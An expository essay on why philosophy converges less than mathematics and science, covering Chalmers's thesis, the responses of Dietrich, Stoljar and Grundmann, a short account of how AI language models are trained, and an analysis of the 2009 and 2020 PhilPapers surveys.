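# Why Philosophy Fails to Converge: The Pessimistic Explanations and Whether They Apply to AI

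## What it means to say that philosophy does not converge

A field converges on a question when its members increasingly agree on the answer over time. Philosophers have converged much less than mathematicians or natural scientists. Many of their general questions about knowledge, reality, mind and value are more than two thousand years old, and they still give incompatible answers. Physicists also disagree about fundamentals at the frontier of particle physics, but behind that frontier they have a large body of settled theory, and measurements that they know to be accurate within stated limits. The philosopher Peter van Inwagen drew this contrast in 2004, writing that the cutting edge of philosophy is "pretty much the whole of it". *Why Isn't There More Progress in Philosophy?* (Chalmers 2014) takes inspiration from this passage.

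Chalmers separates three questions about progress in philosophy: whether there is any (the Existence Question), whether there is as much as in science (the Comparison Question), and why there is not more (the Explanation Question). The third hardly arises unless the answer to one of the first two is no. Dellsén, Lawler and Norton, in *Thinking about Progress*, map the positions that philosophers have taken. Eric Dietrich holds that there has been no progress at all, Chalmers that there has been some but less than in the sciences, and Daniel Stoljar that there has been about as much as anyone could reasonably expect. Herman Cappelen thinks that philosophers have already answered all the big questions.

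Much of this dispute is between compatible claims, since philosophy can have made some progress but less than physics. Chalmers expects both claims to seem true to almost all philosophers. Keren doubts this in *Disagreement, Progress, and the Goal of Philosophy*, citing a survey in which 46.6 per cent of philosophers saw only a little progress and 41.7 per cent saw a lot. These figures do not quite refute Chalmers, because someone can believe that philosophy has made a lot of progress and that physics has made more.

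### The central thesis

Chalmers's central thesis is that there has been no large collective convergence to the truth on the big questions of philosophy. He defines each of these qualifiers.

The big questions of a field at a given time are the ones its members would then count as most important. Chalmers suspects that if philosophers each listed ten, the lists would overlap a lot: how the mind relates to the body, how anyone knows about the external world, whether there is a god, whether people have free will. Convergence over a period is measured only on the questions that were big when the period began, because disagreement is part of what makes a question big, and so a list of today's big questions would show little agreement in any field. Looking at past questions also gives optimists an argument. Stoljar, as Keren reports, argues that philosophers now disagree mostly about different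 questions from those of their predecessors, and that they have converged considerably on the earlier ones.

Collective convergence on an answer is the rise in the community's degree of agreement on it between the start and the end of the period. Chalmers leaves the choice of measure open but suggests a variant of Krippendorff's alpha, a statistic equal to 1 − Do/De, where Do is the observed amount of disagreement between pairs of respondents and De is the amount that chance alone would produce. On a yes-or-no question where chance would make half of all pairs disagree, a community that splits evenly scores 0. One that splits nine to one, so that 18 per cent of pairs disagree, scores 1 − 0.18/0.5, or 0.64. Chalmers also mentions squaring the result, which turns 0.64 into about 0.41. Moving from nine to one to unanimity then adds about 0.59 to the score, more than the 0.41 added by moving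 from an even split to nine to one. This helps with a possible objection, that scientists may start from more agreement and so have less room to converge, because squaring gives more weight to the approach to unanimity, which is common in the sciences and rare in philosophy.

Chalmers counts convergence as large if it matches what the hard sciences achieved on their own big questions over the same period. He includes at least mathematics, physics, chemistry and biology among the hard sciences. He takes no stand on how philosophy compares with the cognitive and social sciences, where convergence has arguably been weaker too.

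"To the truth" is there because a community can also converge on a mistake. Smith (2024) points out in *Philosophical Agreement and Philosophical Progress* that requiring agreement for progress makes sense only if agreement is a reliable sign of the truth.

Chalmers argues for the thesis from two premises. The first is empirical. Philosophers have not converged on any answers, true or false, to the extent that scientists have. In the 2009 survey that he ran with David Bourget, the leading view fell short of 60 per cent on 23 of 30 questions. The second premise is that if there is no large convergence in philosophy, there is no large convergence to the truth. This could fail, though it looks like a truism, because "large" means "as much as in science", and scientists might have converged strongly on falsehoods while philosophers converged weakly on truths. Chalmers can rule this out with only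 the modest assumption that agreement among scientists is at least as likely to be agreement on the truth as agreement among philosophers. One might object that most scientific theories eventually turn out to be false. He replies by posing each question as a choice among a few options that together cover every possibility, so that scientists need only have converged on the right broad class of theory.

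### Progress without large convergence

The thesis leaves room for a good deal of progress, and Chalmers shows how much by dropping the qualifiers one at a time.

There has been some convergence, though not a large amount. He thinks philosophers have moved a long way towards atheism and a shorter way towards physicalism, the view that the mind is ultimately physical. If those views are correct, perhaps 10 to 20 per cent more philosophers in 2009 than in 1809 held true beliefs about the big questions of 1809. That figure is a guess, and theists and dualists would call the same movement regress.

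Without the word "collective", the claim is about individuals or groups. The logical empiricists, for example, may have converged on the truth without persuading the rest of the profession. In *Are Philosophers Absurd?* (2026), Lewis Ross of the LSE builds a more hopeful view on this possibility. He suggests that if progress belongs to the small research communities within philosophy, many big questions may in some sense already have answers. Cappelen goes further and compares philosophers to people searching a haystack for a golden coin, where the group has found the coin once any member has. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because everyone in the search party can recognise a coin, while philosophers have no agreed way of recognising a true answer when they hear one. Dellsén and colleagues add that one thinker's gain may coincide with losses elsewhere, so it cannot by itself amount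 to progress for the field.

Philosophy has plenty of results on smaller questions. Nearly all philosophers accept that knowledge is not just justified true belief, because Edmund Gettier described cases in which someone has a justified true belief and yet does not know. Most such results are negative, ruling out a view, or conditional, showing that one view follows from another. Dellsén and colleagues explain why a negative result can be real progress and still disappoint. The claim that the Earth is a sphere is strictly false, but it captures far more of the truth than the true claim that the Earth is not flat, because it is much more informative.

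Philosophy's record looks better still if it isn't judged by convergence to the truth. Philosophers understand the issues behind the big questions better than their predecessors did, and they have worked out positions that nobody had conceived of before. Keren argues that if philosophy has a primary goal, it is to understand philosophical problems, and that a lack of agreed answers is no evidence that philosophers lag behind scientists in reaching that goal. Chalmers grants that understanding is valuable but sees "something of a lowering of our sights" in settling for it, since many people take up philosophy because they want answers. He also thinks that a community whose experts seriously disagree cannot collectively know the answer, even if some of its members do.

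Dellsén, Lawler and Norton, in *Would Disagreement Undermine Progress?*, attack the link between agreement and progress. Suppose that a field has a collective answer once 80 per cent of its experts accept the same one, and that progress requires a collective answer. A rise from 75 to 85 per cent would then be progress, but a rise from 65 to 75 per cent would not, which seems arbitrary. This is a problem for anyone who ties progress to a threshold, but less so for Chalmers's definition as he wrote it, which counts any rise in agreement as some convergence. Their broader claim, that progress can occur while disagreement grows, is harder to reject. If everyone in a field accepts a false theory and half of them then switch to a true one, the field is both more divided and closer to the truth. On their account, disagreement can destroy the ability to tell which developments were progress. So philosophers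 may have made more progress than their disagreements suggest, but no one can easily say where, and even an optimist has to explain the failure to converge.

### What an explanation has to do

Chalmers begins with premise deniability, the idea that an opponent can reject some premise of almost any argument for a strong philosophical conclusion without giving up much. He thinks this comes closer to describing the problem than explaining it, so he considers seven possible deeper causes.

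- Disciplinary speciation: questions leave philosophy and form a new field once someone finds methods for answering them, so the unanswered ones stay behind.
- Anti-realism: some philosophical questions have no true answer on which opinion could settle.
- Verbal disputes: the parties use a key word in different senses and talk past each other.
- Distance from data: philosophical claims lie further from clear evidence than scientific ones.
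- Sociology: philosophers may, for instance, earn more reward for disagreeing than scientists do.
- Psychology: something about human minds, or about philosophers' minds, keeps them from recognising philosophical truths.
- Evolution: nothing in the environment of early humans favoured a talent for philosophy.

Chalmers thinks that all seven explanations may be partly right but that even together they are insufficient. They have to explain why philosophy converges less than mathematics and science, so a cause that operates equally in all three is not enough on its own. Early humans had no more use for abstract mathematics than for metaphysics, yet mathematicians converge. Scientists, like philosophers, have careers to protect and influential teachers to please, and Chalmers finds it hard to believe that such factors explain why the human genome project succeeded while the mind–body problem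 remains unsolved.

Chalmers concludes that an adequate explanation needs two parts, which he likens to a lock and a key. The lock is whatever is distinctive about philosophical questions, and the key is the psychology or social organisation of the people who try to answer them. A full explanation has to show why these people are badly suited to these questions. If the defect lay only in the people, it would also hold back mathematicians, who belong to the same species and often work in the same universities. But identifying what is peculiar about the questions is not enough to explain why inquirers like us cannot cope with them. Chalmers allows for a version in which philosophical questions are objectively hard for any inquirer, but he is unsure what such hardness would consist in and leans towards the human-centred version.

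### No truth to find, or no real dispute

Two of the seven explanations do not attribute disagreement to limits in the inquirers' abilities. If anti-realism is correct about some domain, there are no facts there for opinions to converge on, so we should expect disagreement to continue. Chalmers has some sympathy for this view of ethics and of certain questions about what exists, but it does not apply to many other philosophical questions. For example, philosophers also disagree about whether moral realism, the view that there are moral facts, is true, and anti-realism about morality does not explain that disagreement. One could extend anti-realism to all of philosophy, but Chalmers finds that neither plausible nor attractive.

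The other explanation is that the parties only seem to disagree. William James told of a man circling a tree while a squirrel on the trunk moves to keep the tree between them. A group was arguing over whether the man goes round the squirrel. He does if "going round" means passing to the north, east, south and west of the squirrel, but not if the phrase means being in front of it, then beside it, then behind it. Chalmers, in *Verbal Disputes*, calls a dispute verbal when it arises wholly because the parties disagree about what some expression means. His test is to ban the expression and see whether they can still find something to disagree about.

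Free will is a good test case. Suppose one philosopher says that freedom is the ability to do what one wants, and another says that it is the ability to be the ultimate origin of one's choices. To find out whether their dispute is merely verbal, we can ban the word "freedom", give each ability its own name, and ask whether moral responsibility requires the ability to originate one's choices. Some pairs of philosophers will still disagree, which shows that their dispute is substantive. Others will find that they agree about how much responsibility each ability supports, and that they differed only over which one to call "freedom". Chalmers believes that the literature on questions of the form "What is X?" is full of such verbal disputes. But clarifying the terms often leaves a substantive dispute, and he thinks it quite implausible that disagreement is merely verbal for a core of questions,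 including the mind–body problem and many questions about what one ought to do.

### How developers make AI language models

If philosophy fails to converge partly because of human limitations, a different sort of inquirer might do better. Chalmers suggests that people could build artificial beings more intelligent than themselves, that those beings could build still more intelligent ones, and that some of the results might finally answer the big questions. How far today's AI systems differ from human inquirers depends in part on how they learn.

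A language model is a neural network, a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values. Developers first train it to predict the next word, or fragment of a word, in an enormous body of mostly human writing, including philosophy. After each batch of predictions, the training program shifts the values slightly to make the words that actually came next more probable, and the model gradually picks up facts, styles and habits of argument from the text. Developers then apply reinforcement learning, in which the model answers set tasks and the program shifts the values to make high-scoring answers more likely. Some scores are verifiable rewards, which come from an automatic check, such as running a piece of code or comparing the answer to a mathematics problem with a known result. Where no automatic check exists, the score has to come from a grader, either a person or another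 AI model. Nobody has an answer key for whether free will is compatible with determinism, so the score for an essay on that question depends on the grader's opinion.

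## The historical record since antiquity

Philosophers have complained for centuries about the lack of agreement in their field. In Part One of the *Discourse on Method* (1637), Descartes wrote that the finest minds had worked on philosophy for centuries and yet "there was no point in it which was not still under dispute". Learned men held many opinions on the same subject, though only one could be correct, so he resolved to treat whatever was merely probable as if it were false. In the first preface to the *Critique of Pure Reason* (1781), Immanuel Kant called metaphysics a battlefield of endless controversies. In the second preface (1787), he wrote that it had not yet found the secure path of a science, as logic, mathematics and physics had.

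Both men thought they had found a method that would end the disputes, but neither method did. Descartes concluded that the soul is entirely separate from the body and easier to know, and philosophers have argued about that ever since. Remarks like these count against any explanation that relies wholly on recent conditions, such as the modern academic career, because Descartes wrote long before philosophers competed for tenure. They do not measure how much philosophers disagreed in 1637 or 1787.

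### Dietrich's case for no progress at all

Eric Dietrich, a philosopher at Binghamton University, argues in *There Is No Progress in Philosophy* (2011) that philosophy makes no progress at all. He notes that philosophers and scientists both rarely persuade their opponents. The consequentialists in his department, who judge actions by their results, keep offering their colleagues new arguments, and the colleagues keep finding errors in them. The biologist David Sloan Wilson has likewise failed to persuade Richard Dawkins that natural selection acts on groups as well as on individuals and genes. Einstein apparently died believing that quantum mechanics was wrong. But Dietrich argues that a better scientific theory wins over the next generation, which philosophical theories never do.

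He illustrates this with a story. Aristotle travels through time to a modern university and attends a physics lecture. He faints when he learns that heavy things fall no faster than light ones in a vacuum and that the same equations describe a falling apple and the Moon's orbit. In biology he faints again when he hears that he was wrong about spontaneous generation. He then attends a metaphysics class, where the professor is lecturing on essences and on being as such. Aristotle knows exactly what the professor is talking about and raises his hand to point out some errors. In an ethics class he recognises virtue ethics at once.

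Dietrich asks only that readers find the story slightly plausible, and it persuades them mainly because they already know that scientists have abandoned Aristotle's physics while some philosophers still defend his ethics. He also chose classes that suit his argument. Aristotle would be lost in a seminar on modal logic, the formal study of possibility and necessity. Dietrich grants that today's metaphysics draws on logics Aristotle could not have imagined, but he regards such novelties as a way of staying current rather than advancing. Whether an ancient thinker could follow a modern class is also a poor test of whether the field has made progress. Euclid could follow much of a school geometry lesson, even though mathematics has advanced a great deal since his time.

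The paper's better evidence is about which old authors still have defenders and which texts people still read. Dietrich quotes the ethicist James Sterba, who observes that nobody now claims Ptolemy or even Newton has the best theory of how the planets move, while Aristotle, Kant and John Stuart Mill all have living defenders who say his theory of ethics is the best. Physicists learn relativity from modern presentations instead of Einstein's papers of 1905 and 1916, because they accept the theory and have no need to argue over his exact words. Philosophers still argue over the exact words of Gottlob Frege and Ludwig Wittgenstein, because they find those authors important without agreeing that they were right.

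Reading lists and journals show that philosophers still study old authors and defend old positions, but this is consistent with slow progress as well as with none. Grundmann, in *Progress and Historical Reflection in Philosophy*, points out that physicists keep getting new evidence from new instruments, whereas philosophers rely largely on intuitions and a priori reasoning (reasoning that does not depend on observation), and this evidence changes little over time. Old positions would therefore stay tenable for longer even if the field were advancing. Rereading old authors may also help philosophers notice their mistakes.

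Grundmann also lists thirteen results that he believes most philosophers now accept. One comes from Max Black, who in 1952 described a universe containing only two indistinguishable spheres, which persuaded most of his colleagues that two things can be exactly alike. Another comes from Hilary Putnam, who imagined a "Super-Spartan" in severe pain with no disposition to show it, which counted heavily against the view that all talk about the mind can be translated into talk about dispositions to behave. If even a few of these results hold up, Dietrich is wrong to say that philosophy has not progressed "one iota". But Grundmann grants that most of the results are negative and the rest are narrow. He also chose his favourites, and he gives no earlier figures to show how far opinion moved.

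Smith doubts that agreement among philosophers is good evidence of truth, and uses Condorcet's jury theorem to explain why. If 101 people vote independently on a yes-or-no question and each has a 60 per cent chance of being right, the majority will be right about 98 per cent of the time, and a larger group would be right even more often. If each has only a 40 per cent chance, the majority will be wrong about 98 per cent of the time. Smith argues that on many philosophical questions there is no good reason to think that philosophers are more likely to be right than wrong, since people tend to weigh evidence in favour of what they already believe.

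Dietrich's explanation of why philosophers deny all this is mostly rhetoric. He says that they suffer from anosognosia, a condition in which patients deny a disability such as blindness or paralysis. On his account, they deny the lack of progress because they cannot live with the thought of taking public money to work in a field that never advances. The diagnosis assumes that philosophy has made no progress, which is the point in dispute, so it cannot support that conclusion. He is somewhat more persuasive when he observes that philosophers who tell him the field has found a true theory name theories that contradict one another, and that each names the theory he or she works on.

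Dietrich, developing ideas from Thomas Nagel and Colin McGinn, explains the stalemate by arguing that every philosophical problem looks different from different points of view and that none of these views can prevail. One of his examples partly undermines this claim. Philosophers once held that water merely happens to be H2O, since people had to discover it by observation. In 1970 Saul Kripke argued that such identities, if true, could not have been otherwise. Dietrich says this demolished the older view, which later came back, and that both views now have defenders. But Grundmann includes a more general lesson of Kripke's work among his thirteen results, that whether a truth is necessary is a separate question from whether it can be known a priori. Most philosophers have kept this distinction, even though the dispute about identities continues.

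### Hilbert's 23 problems and Russell's book

*Why Isn't There More Progress in Philosophy?* compares philosophy with mathematics by counting solved problems. The mathematician David Hilbert published a list of 23 open problems in 1900. By Chalmers's 2014 count, mathematicians had clearly solved around ten of them, with universal agreement, and partly solved another seven. For philosophy, Chalmers uses the problems in Bertrand Russell's 1912 book *The Problems of Philosophy*. He writes that none of them has led to universal agreement and almost none has come close. The recent AI proofs in mathematics came after his count and can only have widened the gap.

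The two lists are not well matched. Hilbert was addressing fellow researchers and looked for problems that were difficult but within reach. Russell was writing a short introduction for general readers, and most of his problems were much older than Hilbert's. Their age makes the philosophers' record look worse, because philosophers have had more time to solve them. It also makes the comparison less fair, because the easy problems of that age have already been solved and so are not on the list. Old problems in mathematics offer a check on how much this matters. The ancient Greeks tried and failed to square the circle and trisect the angle with ruler and compasses, and in the nineteenth century mathematicians proved that neither can be done. At least in mathematics, then, people can fail to solve a problem for two thousand years and still reach consensus on it.

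The questions also differ in kind. Most of Hilbert's are precise enough for mathematicians to recognise a solution. His first problem, the continuum hypothesis, concerns whether any infinite set is larger than the set of whole numbers and smaller than the set of real numbers. Kurt Gödel and Paul Cohen showed that it can be neither proved nor disproved from the standard axioms. Experts accept that result but still disagree about whether the problem has a true answer at all, which is partly a philosophical question. Chalmers replies similarly to critics who point to unsettled questions within science, such as how to interpret quantum mechanics. If these exceptions are themselves philosophical, they strengthen the contrast between philosophy and both mathematics and science.

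The score for Russell's book depends on how one words the problems. Grundmann thinks Chalmers overstates the case, because Russell discussed scepticism and idealism about the external world, and both are now clearly minority positions. Chalmers answers that the bigger question was always how anyone knows about the external world, and philosophers have not agreed on that. Both scores depend so much on judgement that their ratio means little, but a fairer choice of problems seems unlikely to close a gap between ten clear solutions and none.

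### Questions that leave the field

Optimists reply to lists like Russell's by pointing to disciplinary speciation, in which questions leave philosophy once people can answer them. Russell made the same point himself in his last chapter. Physics, psychology, logic, linguistics and economics are among the fields that formed this way. Speciation also offers another reading of Dietrich's story. Aristotle counted physics as part of philosophy, so by the boundaries of his own day, the physics lecture shocks him because philosophers and their successors have made so much progress. He finds the metaphysics class familiar because the questions that people learned to answer are now taught in other departments.

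Chalmers thinks that speciation leaves a good deal unexplained. The new fields have often not answered the original philosophical question. Psychologists have learned a great deal about the mind without settling how it relates to the body, and linguists have not settled the deepest questions about meaning. Convergence can also be measured from 1809 or 1909, after physics had separated from philosophy. Several fields split off later, but Chalmers thinks that they resolved only a small fraction of the big questions philosophy had at the starting date. Even if philosophy got credit for those answers, it would still have converged far less than the hard sciences.

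Chalmers's main objection is that speciation explains why the questions still called "philosophy" are unsettled, whichever they happen to be, but not why free will and the mind–body problem are among them while the motion of the planets is not. Similarly, everyone in a hospital ward is ill because patients go home when they recover, but this doesn't explain why a particular patient has failed to get better. Chalmers considers the possibility that all questions are equally ready for an answer and luck determines which are answered first, but he finds it implausible.

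I think this objection succeeds against speciation as a complete explanation, although it does not touch the optimists' more modest point.

 The questions that remain in philosophy are still a biased sample of everything that philosophers have ever asked.

### Old problems and their successors

In *Is there Progress in Philosophy?*, Daniel Stoljar defends philosophy's record without counting physics or psychology in its favour. He is answering a remark by Francis Crick, the co-discoverer of the structure of DNA, that no philosopher has solved a problem. Stoljar offers two counterexamples, which depend on a distinction between a topic, such as the relation of mind and body, which can last for millennia, and the particular questions people ask about it, which change.

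His first case is the mind–body problem as Descartes posed it. Descartes identified matter with extension, or taking up space. Geometry gave him a clear idea of extension, and he argued that extension could not produce thought, so materialism must be false. Philosophers and scientists later came to see matter as something that fills space and whose nature is open to investigation. Even if Descartes was right that extension cannot produce thought, it no longer follows that matter cannot.

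The second case is David Hume's problem of induction. Hume argued that nobody can rationally infer that all emeralds are green from the fact that all observed emeralds have been green. On Stoljar's reading, he assumed that a rational inference requires premises that logically guarantee the conclusion. Nearly all philosophers now reject that assumption, because premises can also support a conclusion by making it probable. This case is weaker than the first because Hume also considered reasoning from probability, and argued that it assumes the future will resemble the past, which is the point in question.

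Stoljar expects critics to say that each problem has a successor that remains open. He replies that the same is true in every field. A historian who shows that the First World War caused the Second has made progress, even though she can then ask what caused the First. He also sees no difficulty in the fact that both solutions reject something. Each problem is a set of plausible claims that cannot all be true, so any solution has to give one of them up. Mathematicians likewise count Hilbert's tenth problem as solved, although it asked for a general procedure for deciding whether certain equations have whole-number solutions and the proof shows that no such procedure exists.

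This is a good answer to Dietrich, but a weaker one to Chalmers. Philosophers are still divided on the question as Chalmers broadly words it, whether the mind is physical. Stoljar divides questions more finely, by the assumptions behind them, and so finds more that philosophers have solved. Dividing scientific questions in the same way would also increase the number that scientists have solved. Stoljar concludes only that philosophers have solved reasonably many big problems, which is compatible with Chalmers's thesis.

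Timothy Williamson argues in *Must do better* (2006) that philosophers know more about truth and realism than they did forty years earlier, because they have learned to state their intuitions with much greater logical precision. He also thinks they need to become much more rigorous. The essay grew out of a 2004 conference, and a review of the resulting book, *Truth and Realism*, in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews described the overall effect as "rather dispiriting". Chalmers accepts that philosophers knew much more in 2004 than in 1964, but says little of the new knowledge answers the big questions.

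### The missing surveys

Chalmers says a proper test would need surveys of philosophers from 1809, 1909 and regular intervals since. Philosophers would be asked each time to name the big questions and to answer both those and the big questions from earlier surveys. The test would also need similar surveys of mathematicians, physicists, chemists and biologists. Nobody conducted these surveys, but Chalmers predicts that they would have shown much less convergence in philosophy than in the other fields.

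Without such surveys, everyone has to choose examples, and they can easily overlook questions that are no longer controversial. Chalmers suggests that whether all people are equal may once have been a big question that philosophers have since settled. Dietrich would give philosophers little credit for this, since he says that political leaders and activists changed people's minds about slavery and most philosophers had to catch up. He adds that philosophers still disagree about why slavery is wrong. The two could accept the same history and judge it differently, because Chalmers is asking whether opinion converged and Dietrich is asking whether philosophers found the explanation.

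Chalmers and Bourget ran their first survey in 2009, so direct measurements of how philosophers' views have shifted cover less than two decades. Even a complete set of surveys would require deciding whom to count as a philosopher. If people who study physics and the human mind count in 1809 but not in 2009, some of the apparent change in opinion will come from the change in who is counted.

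## Surveys of what philosophers believe

The philosophers David Bourget and David Chalmers surveyed their profession in 2009 and 2020, and 30 of the questions were the same both times. These PhilPapers surveys are the best direct evidence of how much philosophers agree and whether their views are converging.

In *What Do Philosophers Believe?*, Bourget and Chalmers (2013) report on the first survey. They invited all 1,972 regular faculty members at 99 leading departments, and 931 (47 per cent) completed it. Most of the departments came from the Philosophical Gourmet Report's ranking, and 80 of the 99 were in the United States or the United Kingdom. The questions were brief, for instance "Mind: physicalism or non-physicalism?", and each offered two to four answers. Respondents could "accept" an answer, "lean toward" it, skip the question or pick one of nine other responses, for example that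 they were undecided, the question was too unclear or there is no fact of the matter.

The main results combine people who accept an answer with those who lean toward it, which hides how firmly they hold their views. About 71 per cent said that there is a priori knowledge, and most of them accepted this outright. About 41 per cent said that aesthetic value is objective, but two-thirds of those only leaned that way. All other responses, including skipped questions, are grouped under "other".

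Bourget and Chalmers (2023) describe the second, much larger survey in *Philosophers on Philosophy*. They invited 7,685 philosophers, this time including members of lower-ranked departments and people around the world who publish in English, and 1,785 (23 per cent) completed it. Everyone received 40 main questions and ten drawn at random from a further 60, and could also answer the remaining 50.

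Comparing the headline figures from the two surveys is misleading because the second used a wider sample. This accounts for most of the apparent fall in support for physicalism, from 56.5 to 51.9 per cent, and the apparent rise in belief in God, from 14.6 to 18.9 per cent. Bourget and Chalmers therefore also picked out 100 departments that resembled the original 99. Among the 648 respondents from those departments, support for physicalism was slightly higher than in the first survey, at 57.4 per cent, and belief in God was lower, at 12.5 per cent.

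They also compared the answers of people who took part both times. The table below gives both comparisons, in percentages, and counts only respondents who chose a single answer. In the table, non-sceptical realists believe that there is an external world and that people can know about it. Compatibilists think that people can have free will even if earlier events determine everything they do. Deontologists hold that some acts are wrong even when they have the best results, and virtue ethicists start from what makes a good character. In Newcomb's problem, a player can take either a closed box or both that box and an open one containing a thousand dollars. A very reliable predictor has put a million dollars in the closed box only if she expected the player to take that box alone.

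| Question | Answer | Departments, 2009 | Departments, 2020 | Same people, 2009 | Same people, 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| External world | Non-sceptical realism | 81.6 | 83.2 | 81.9 | 79.8 |
| God | Atheism | 72.8 | 74.2 | 78.6 | 77.2 |
| Free will | Compatibilism | 59.1 | 62.8 | 60.8 | 62.0 |
| Mind | Physicalism | 56.5 | 57.4 | 61.1 | 59.3 |
| Normative ethics | Deontology | 25.9 | 22.5 | 22.8 | 20.8 |
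| | Consequentialism | 23.6 | 21.3 | 29.4 | 23.7 |
| | Virtue ethics | 18.2 | 18.2 | 16.0 | 18.7 |
| Newcomb's problem | Two boxes | 31.4 | 31.2 | 35.0 | 33.5 |
| | One box | 21.3 | 20.1 | 23.1 | 21.7 |

The figures for Newcomb's problem are low partly because it is a specialised topic. About 40 per cent of the full 2020 sample skipped it or said they did not know it well enough to answer. Most philosophers do know the three theories in normative ethics, but each has the support of less than a third of respondents.

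### Measuring agreement

One simple measure of agreement is the probability that two randomly chosen respondents who both took a side took the same side. In 2009, 56.5 per cent of respondents favoured physicalism about the mind and 27.1 per cent favoured non-physicalism. Among those who took a side, 67.6 per cent were therefore physicalists and 32.4 per cent non-physicalists, so two of them chosen at random would agree with probability 0.676² + 0.324², or 0.56. This two-to-one majority makes agreement only slightly more likely than an even split would, which would give 0.50. On the external world, where 4.8 per cent favoured scepticism and 4.3 per cent idealism, the probability of agreement is 0.81.

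The external world question had three answers, so an even split would have given only 0.33, which means the two figures are not directly comparable. In *Why Isn't There More Progress in Philosophy?*, Chalmers suggests measuring agreement on many questions at once with Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for this. If chance agreement is defined as the agreement an even split would produce, the formula gives 0.12 for the mind, 0.72 for the external world and 0.01 for normative ethics. Alpha can also handle people who have no view on some questions, and it can treat a disagreement between similar answers as smaller than one between very different ones.

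Leaving out the "other" responses makes philosophers look more united. If every pair that includes such a respondent counts as a disagreement, the figure for the mind falls from 0.56 to 0.39. That overstates disagreement, because someone who skips a question has not disagreed with anybody. The choice also affects the results for the whole survey. Chalmers includes the "other" responses when he counts 23 questions without a 60 per cent majority. When Bourget and Chalmers leave them out, they find eleven views with roughly 70 per cent support or more, including compatibilism.

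Counting questions also overstates the number of separate disputes, because philosophers' answers to different questions tend to be related. In 2020, theism and physicalism had a correlation of −0.52, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 or −1 a perfect one. Theism had a correlation of 0.45 with libertarianism about free will, the view that people have free will and could not have it if earlier events determined their choices. But overall the answers are only loosely related. Bourget and Chalmers found that the ten most informative answers together explained only about 12 per cent of the variation in answers.

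Philosophers expected less agreement than the 2009 survey found. In a companion survey, 216 members of the target group guessed how their colleagues would answer, and their guesses were off by about 15 percentage points on average. The group underestimated support for the most popular view on 23 of the 30 questions, and on four of those it expected a different view to lead. For example, the group expected an even split on whether there is a real distinction between truths that depend only on meaning and truths that depend on facts about the world, but 71 per cent of those who took a side said that there is.

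One would expect rough guesses to underestimate large majorities somewhat, since an estimate of a view with 87 per cent support has much more room to be too low than too high. This explanation is less plausible when the group guesses 50 per cent and the actual figure is 71. Much of the historical case for pessimism relies on philosophers' impressions of their field, which may therefore exaggerate how divided it is.

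### Changes between 2009 and 2020

The next table shows the simple measure for both years. Each figure, calculated from the published percentages, is the probability that two randomly chosen respondents who took a side would agree.

| Question | Even split | Departments, 2009 | Departments, 2020 | Same people, 2009 | Same people, 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| External world | 0.33 | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.78 |
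| God | 0.50 | 0.72 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.79 |
| Free will | 0.33 | 0.53 | 0.57 | 0.53 | 0.58 |
| Mind | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.57 | 0.59 | 0.58 |
| Normative ethics | 0.33 | 0.34 | 0.34 | 0.35 | 0.34 |
| Newcomb's problem | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.52 |

Across comparable departments, agreement rose slightly on four of the six questions and stayed flat on the other two. Among people who answered both times, it rose only on free will and fell slightly on four questions. Most of these changes are too small to mean much, because even if both samples had been random, chance could easily have moved a figure near 60 per cent by two or three points.

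For the other questions, raw changes are hard to interpret because the 2020 form made it easier to endorse several answers at once, which took people out of the single-answer counts. Bourget and Chalmers therefore focus on swings. PhilPeople, which hosts the 2020 results, in effect defines the swing toward an answer as the change in its share minus the average change across all answers to that question. For example, support for classical logic fell by 11.8 points, while support for non-classical logic rose by 1.6. The average change was a fall of 5.1 points, so the swing away from classical logic was 6.7 points.

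That was one of the largest swings in the comparable departments, and it went against the majority view. A swing of 4.3 points toward the Humean view of laws of nature, on which laws only summarise the regularities in what happens, also went against the majority. Other swings favoured the leading view. Contextualism, which holds that whether it is correct to say that someone "knows" something depends on the speaker's context, gained 5.1 points. On two questions, a different view took the lead. One concerned aesthetic value, which more philosophers thought objective than subjective in 2009, by 41.0 to 34.5 per cent. In 2020 the two views were almost level, with the subjective view just ahead. Overall, opinion shifted a little in several directions, with no general movement toward consensus.

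Some of the shifts happened because different people answered. In the comparable departments, belief in a priori knowledge rose from 71.1 to 74.8 per cent, but among people who took both surveys it fell from 73.9 to 71.5 per cent. Bourget and Chalmers found that views that did better across departments than among the same individuals were often ones that younger philosophers favoured. New generations can therefore shift opinion in philosophy too, but the shifts over these eleven years were only a few points, far short of the wholesale change that Dietrich sees in science.

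Most swings among the same people were below two points. Bourget and Chalmers take this to support the common impression that philosophers seldom change their minds. The inference is weaker than it looks, because changes in opposite directions cancel out. If a tenth of respondents had switched from physicalism to non-physicalism and another tenth had switched the other way, the swing would have been zero.

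### Whether specialists agree more

If more study could settle philosophical questions, we would expect specialists to agree more than other philosophers about the questions they study. On some questions they do. In 2020, among those who chose one of the listed answers, 23 per cent of decision theorists would take one box in Newcomb's problem, compared with 46 per cent of other philosophers. Among specialists in gender, race and sexuality, 95 per cent said that gender is social, compared with 72 per cent of others. Among philosophers of mind, 67 per cent favoured physicalism, compared with 61 per cent of others.

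On other questions, specialists are more divided than other philosophers. In 2020, 54 per cent of logicians supported classical logic, compared with 73 per cent of non-logicians. In 2009, epistemologists, who study knowledge and justified belief, split almost evenly over whether a belief's justification depends only on what is internal to the believer's mind. About two-thirds of other philosophers who took a side said it does not. Across all the 2009 questions, the shares of specialists and non-specialists choosing a given answer differed by about 9 percentage points on average. Specialists' views do seem to differ from those of other philosophers, but specialists are not consistently closer to agreement.

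Specialists in 2009 also rejected the choice they were offered more often than non-specialists did (15.4 per cent of the time, against 12.2 per cent), for instance by accepting an intermediate view or calling the question unclear. Thirty-nine per cent of specialists rejected the choice between empiricism and rationalism, which are rival views about how far knowledge comes from experience. Learning about a question may therefore sometimes lead philosophers to want a better one, and a measure that leaves out "other" responses will miss this.

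Even where specialists agree, studying the question may not be the reason. In 2020, 78 per cent of philosophers of religion who took a side were theists, compared with 17 per cent of other philosophers. People who already believe in God have a reason to take up the philosophy of religion, so this difference may be only weak evidence that the arguments for theism are good. Bourget and Chalmers say that their data cannot show whether people's views influence their choice of speciality or the other way round. To find out, someone would have to survey students before they choose a speciality and again some years later.

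Decision theory may be a better case for expertise. Few people have a view on Newcomb's problem before they study philosophy, so decision theorists are less likely to have chosen their field because of that view, though they may have picked it up from their teachers. The samples are also small, with only 31 respondents in 2009 listing decision theory as a speciality and 47 listing the philosophy of religion.

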